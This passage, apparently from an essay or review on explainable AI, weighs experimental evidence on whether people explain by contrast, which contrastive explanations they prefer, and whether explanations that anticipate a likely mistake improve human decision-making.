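Most training methods adjust a network's parameters in small steps that reduce the error, so they could get stuck at settings that no small step improves, even though much better ones exist. Räz asks why this usually doesn't happen to deep networks. Mathematicians have proved that, for some kinds of data, it can't happen to linear networks with one hidden layer, and they are trying to extend such results to more realistic networks. Even a complete result of this kind would explain only why networks fit their training data so well,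 which overfitted networks also do.

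## What experiments with people show

Mathematicians can explain a fact without a foil, but people may still want explanations that have one, or benefit from them. AI researchers who recommend contrastive explanations often rely on Miller's survey, and they make three claims that are easy to confuse: that people explain things by contrast, that they prefer contrastive explanations, and that such explanations help them. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, an applicant refused a loan might be pleased to hear that she would have got it with an income of 52, but still not know whether 51 would have been enough.

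### Whether people explain by contrast

Jacovi and colleagues based their method partly on the assumption that people intuitively produce and interpret explanations contrastively. Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of assumption in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*. Annotators read 100 short biographies of psychologists, surgeons, nurses, dentists and physicians, and highlighted the words that answered a question about each person's profession. The question was either plain, such as "Why is this person described as a surgeon?", or included a foil, such as "Why a surgeon rather than a dentist?" Three people annotated each biography for each version of the question.

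Participants highlighted eight words on average without a foil and four with one. In the biography of a surgeon who had trained in facial and neck surgery, for example, they highlighted "medical degree" only without a foil, presumably because people in other medical professions have one too.

Eberle and colleagues used Cohen's kappa to measure how far the highlighting agreed, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa between the two versions ranged from 0.4 for physicians to 0.73 for dentists, about the same as between people who had answered the same version. They conclude that people choose similar words with or without a foil, though more selectively with one, and that people don't necessarily explain by contrast unless the question asks for it.

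Agreement in the range that Eberle and colleagues found doesn't mean that the foil made little difference. Suppose a biography has 60 words, and someone highlights eight for the plain question and four of those eight for the contrastive one. Kappa is then 0.63, well within that range, although the foil halved the number of highlighted words.

The plain question may also have had an implied foil. The instructions for both versions listed the five professions, so annotators could have read "Why a surgeon?" as "Why a surgeon rather than one of the other four?" The shorter answers may also be partly due to the procedure, because only annotators of the contrastive version were told to leave out words that fitted the other profession, and only they had to pass a trial round first. The experiment shows that naming a foil shortens an answer, but it is weaker evidence about what people do when nobody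 names one.

Eberle and colleagues made the same comparison for models, using attribution methods that subtract the foil's score. On the biographies, contrastive and plain attributions correlated at 0.88 to 0.93 for RoBERTa, a text classifier, but at 0.38 to 0.62 for T5, which generates its answer as text. Neither kind of attribution matched the human highlighting clearly better. On film reviews with only two possible verdicts, the two kinds were almost identical, as expected, since evidence for one verdict is evidence against the other. Eberle and colleagues think a foil is more useful for models that generate text, where there are far more alternatives.

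Other evidence supports the claim that people explain by contrast. Besch and Gerstenberg cite a 2017 experiment by Chin-Parker and Cantelon in which people who explained why an item belonged to one category implicitly referred to another.

### Working out what someone meant by "why"

Besch and Gerstenberg's own experiment, with Sally and the open window, studied the listener. The foils that people chose corresponded most closely to judgements of what could have happened instead. They corresponded poorly to predictions of what would happen next. In an analysis of individual choices, those predictions did worse than assuming that every foil was equally likely.

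The reason may be that the question itself gives the reader information. In one version of the story, Frank wants cooler air, and the air conditioning would work better than the window. Before anyone acts, a reader might expect Frank to do something about the heat. Once Sally has opened the window, the reader can infer that she is hot too, or wants to do Frank a favour. The natural foil is then that Sally turned on the air conditioning, which no longer involves Frank.

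Participants had to choose one of three foils, even if they took the question as a plain request for Sally's reason, so the experiment can't show that every why-question has a foil. They also assumed that the person asking knew as much about the situation as they did, which is seldom true of a loan applicant. Because participants read the questions, they couldn't hear whether the speaker stressed "Sally" or "window".

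A chatbot must also infer the foil when a user asks "why?". Besch and Gerstenberg gave the fifteen stories to four language models and sampled each model's choice of foil 50 times per story. Llama-3.1-70B's most frequent choice matched people's most frequent choice in twelve stories, and GPT-5.2's did in ten. The smaller Mistral-7B matched in six and Qwen2.5-7B in five, while random guessing among three options would match in five on average.

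Even the two better models didn't seem to find the foil the way people do. When Besch and Gerstenberg asked them separately what could have happened instead, their answers predicted their choice of foil much less well than people's answers did. The most recent of the four models is from 2025, so newer ones may do better. For now, Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that chatbot users may need to state the foil.

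### Which explanations people prefer

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) tested whether the shorter answers that a foil allows please people. The agents in the study choose actions from explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Programmers write the rules for such agents, so these were not learned models, and their explanations could be exact, which explanations of a neural network usually can't be.

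One of Winikoff's examples is an agent that wants coffee. It can get free coffee from a kitchen if it has a staff card, better coffee from a colleague called Ann if she is in her office, or good but expensive coffee from a shop. The agent fetches its own card and goes to the kitchen. The full answer to "Why did you get your own card?" has six parts:

- it wanted kitchen coffee
- its own card was available
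- a staff card was available
- Ann was not in her office
- it prefers its own card to a colleague's
- it prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

When asked why it got its own card instead of a colleague's, the program leaves out everything that would have been the same with the colleague's card. It answers only that its own card was available and that it prefers to use it. Winikoff compared full and contrastive answers on 1,000 randomly generated sets of goals and plans. Beyond about ten parts, full answers could keep getting longer while the typical contrastive answer stayed roughly the same length.

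Winikoff showed people three scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone. One group received full explanations, one received contrastive explanations, and one received none. Winikoff analysed 104 of the 161 responses, excluding people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust.

At the end, everyone saw both explanations for each scenario and chose between them. People preferred the contrastive explanation in two of the pancake scenarios and the full one in the third. They preferred the full explanation in one of the drone scenarios and had no clear preference in the other two. The groups that had received explanations earlier did not differ significantly in how they rated the explanations' quality or level of detail. So people don't consistently prefer contrastive explanations, at least for agents like these.

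However, median trust on a five-point scale was higher in the group with contrastive explanations, at 3.5 for the robot and 3.67 for the drone, against 3.0 and 3.17 in the group with full explanations. Participants in the contrastive group were also more confident that the agent had acted correctly in two of the six scenarios, and felt they understood it better in one. The result on understanding is weak evidence, because six separate tests at the usual 5% threshold have about a one in four chance of producing at least one false positive.

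Giving people explanations wasn't clearly better than giving them none. In two scenarios, people given full explanations were less confident that the agent had acted correctly than people given no explanation, even though participants in those scenarios preferred the full explanation to the contrastive one. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations put people off, but the experiment didn't vary length separately from content.

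### Learning from a likely mistake

An explanation can also help someone get better at a task. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tested this with 628 people recruited online. Participants read about fictional characters and picked the best of seven exercises for each. One character, Natalie, is 62, does little exercise, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The simulated AI suggests pilates.

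A one-sided explanation lists everything in favour of pilates, including that it is low-intensity and that people often do it indoors and in groups, as Natalie prefers. The contrastive version says that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, but that pilates does more for flexibility. To produce it, Buçinca and colleagues trained a model on the choices of other lay people and used it to predict a wrong answer that people were likely to give. A second model, trained on an expert's choices, scored both exercises on each aspect of the task. The difference between the scores determined the content of the explanation, much as in contrastive attribution, and GPT-4 turned it into prose.

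Everyone answered five questions without help, then fourteen under one of five conditions, then another five without help. These are the results, with the final scores adjusted for how well people did at the start:

| Help with the fourteen questions | Correct in the final test | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | – |
| One-sided explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% | 54% |
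| Contrast with the participant's own earlier choice | 43% | 59% |
| Contrast with a predicted mistake | 47% | 58% |

People who had seen contrasts with predicted mistakes scored eight percentage points higher in the final test than people who had seen one-sided explanations, a gap of less than half a question out of five. The effect size was 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.60), so the gap was about a third of the typical spread between participants. This is a modest but credible gain from a session of only fourteen questions, though nobody tested whether it lasted.

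The comparison with people who had no AI is less reliable. Buçinca and colleagues excluded participants with AI support who scored below 20% or kept choosing the same exercise, but describe no such rule for the group without AI. This difference could make all four kinds of help look better than they were, but it shouldn't favour contrastive explanations over one-sided ones.

The contrasts did not stop people from following bad advice. The AI was wrong on four of the fourteen questions, and on those, people with AI support were right 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without it. This was partly because the predicted foil was an even worse choice than the AI's suggestion on all four questions, so someone who compared the two carefully would still end up with a wrong answer. Using the best exercise as the foil might have worked differently, but a system that could identify the best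 exercise would have suggested it.

Participants learned which exercises suit which people, but this is also not the same as understanding the AI. When the AI made one of its planned mistakes, its suggestion came from the model of lay people's choices, while the explanation still used the expert model's scores. It gave a reason for preferring one exercise to another but did not describe how the AI had arrived at its suggestion. This may not matter much to someone learning a task, but a refused loan applicant needs to know how the lender's rule treated her, which a good lesson in personal finance wouldn't tell her.

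### When the foil is not the person's own

A contrastive explanation leaves out whatever fact and foil share, which can be what puzzles someone who had another foil in mind. Winikoff thinks this may be why people preferred the full explanation in the third pancake scenario. The robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive explanation compared this with tossing it. It therefore didn't mention that the pancake was ready to flip, which someone who had expected the robot to wait would want to know. This is plausible, but Winikoff did not ask participants which alternative they had expected.

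Buçinca and colleagues come closer to a test, because one of their groups saw contrasts with a randomly chosen exercise. That group scored only two percentage points higher in the final test than people with one-sided explanations. People whose foil was a predicted mistake scored six points higher than the random group, though this difference could be chance (p = 0.09). Most of the gain therefore seems to come from addressing a mistake people are likely to make, rather than from the comparison itself. They add that even a random exercise from the list usually suited the character in some way. A random foil might do more harm in medicine, where most treatments would make no sense for a given patient.

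The surest way to get the right foil is to ask for it. In the group that chose first, the explanation compared the AI's suggestion with the participant's own choice. Yet this group did no better than the group with predicted mistakes, and not significantly better than the group with one-sided explanations, possibly because participants who agreed with the AI got a one-sided explanation, so the group saw fewer contrasts. Participants in this group also felt less competent and less free in their decisions, perhaps because they kept seeing explanations of why the AI's choice was better than theirs.

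There is a case for predicting the foil in systems that give advice, provided the prediction is accurate. Buçinca and colleagues used one model for everybody, although people's choices varied widely, and they expect a model of each individual to work better. Where professional guidelines exist, the action recommended in them is an obvious foil. Buçinca and colleagues cite a study by Jacobs and colleagues in which clinicians said they wanted to know why an AI's choice differed from the standard of care. A refused loan applicant already knows the decision, so the lender can ask what she expected without making her commit to an answer first.

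### Satisfaction and understanding

Several of these results rely on self-reports. Winikoff's experiment measured understanding by participants' agreement with a statement that they understood, and didn't test whether they could predict what the robot would do next. The higher trust is desirable only because the agents had acted sensibly. The experiment can't show whether contrastive explanations would also have raised trust in an agent that had made a mistake.

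Buçinca and colleagues measured both feelings and performance, and found no correlation among people with AI support between how competent they felt and how much they had learned. People who had seen one-sided explanations felt about as competent as those who had seen contrasts with predicted mistakes, but did worse in the final test. People who felt more connected to the AI, a measure that included trust in it, were more accurate but also followed its wrong suggestions more often. A satisfaction survey would not have shown the main benefit of the contrasts and might have favored a design that led people to rely too much on the AI.

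The benefit also varied from person to person. Among people who saw contrasts with predicted mistakes, those who scored high on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking got 52% on the final test, and those who scored low got 42%. People who dislike weighing alternatives may gain less from an explanation that presents one.

Asking people to predict a system's output is a better check on whether they understand it. *Features of Explainability* (2022) uses this approach to compare counterfactual and causal explanations. Participants saw the output of a simulated app that judges whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. A causal explanation might be that a man is over the limit because he had five drinks, and a counterfactual one that he would have been under it if he had had two. Both point to the same critical feature, so comparing them tests the form of the explanation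 rather than the choice of facts. Participants then predicted the app's output, and separate questionnaires measured their trust and satisfaction. Correct predictions don't necessarily show that the explanations helped, because most people already know that drinking more makes someone more likely to be over the limit.

Winikoff cites an experiment on self-driving cars by Omeiza and colleagues, in which contrastive explanations did not significantly improve understanding compared with plain "why" explanations. But people who received contrastive explanations were significantly better at working out who was accountable for a collision or near miss. That ability may be closer to what a refused loan applicant needs, since she has to decide whether the lender made an error or applied its rule correctly.

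### Comparisons that people did not see

Participants in these experiments compared one profession, exercise, action or input with another. None were told what a different model would have decided, or how the system would have behaved after training on other data. The experiments therefore provide little evidence on whether contrasts with other models or other data help people.

The admissions experiment by Lee and colleagues assigned scores from two models at random, but each officer saw only one score per applicant and no comparison of the two models' scores. One could extend it by showing some officers both scores and the reason the models disagreed, then checking whether they reviewed the disputed applications more carefully. A similar experiment could give refused loan applicants an input contrast, a model contrast or a data contrast. It would need to measure whether they could predict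 the lender's other decisions and whether they could tell a refusal worth challenging from one that almost any reasonable rule would have produced.
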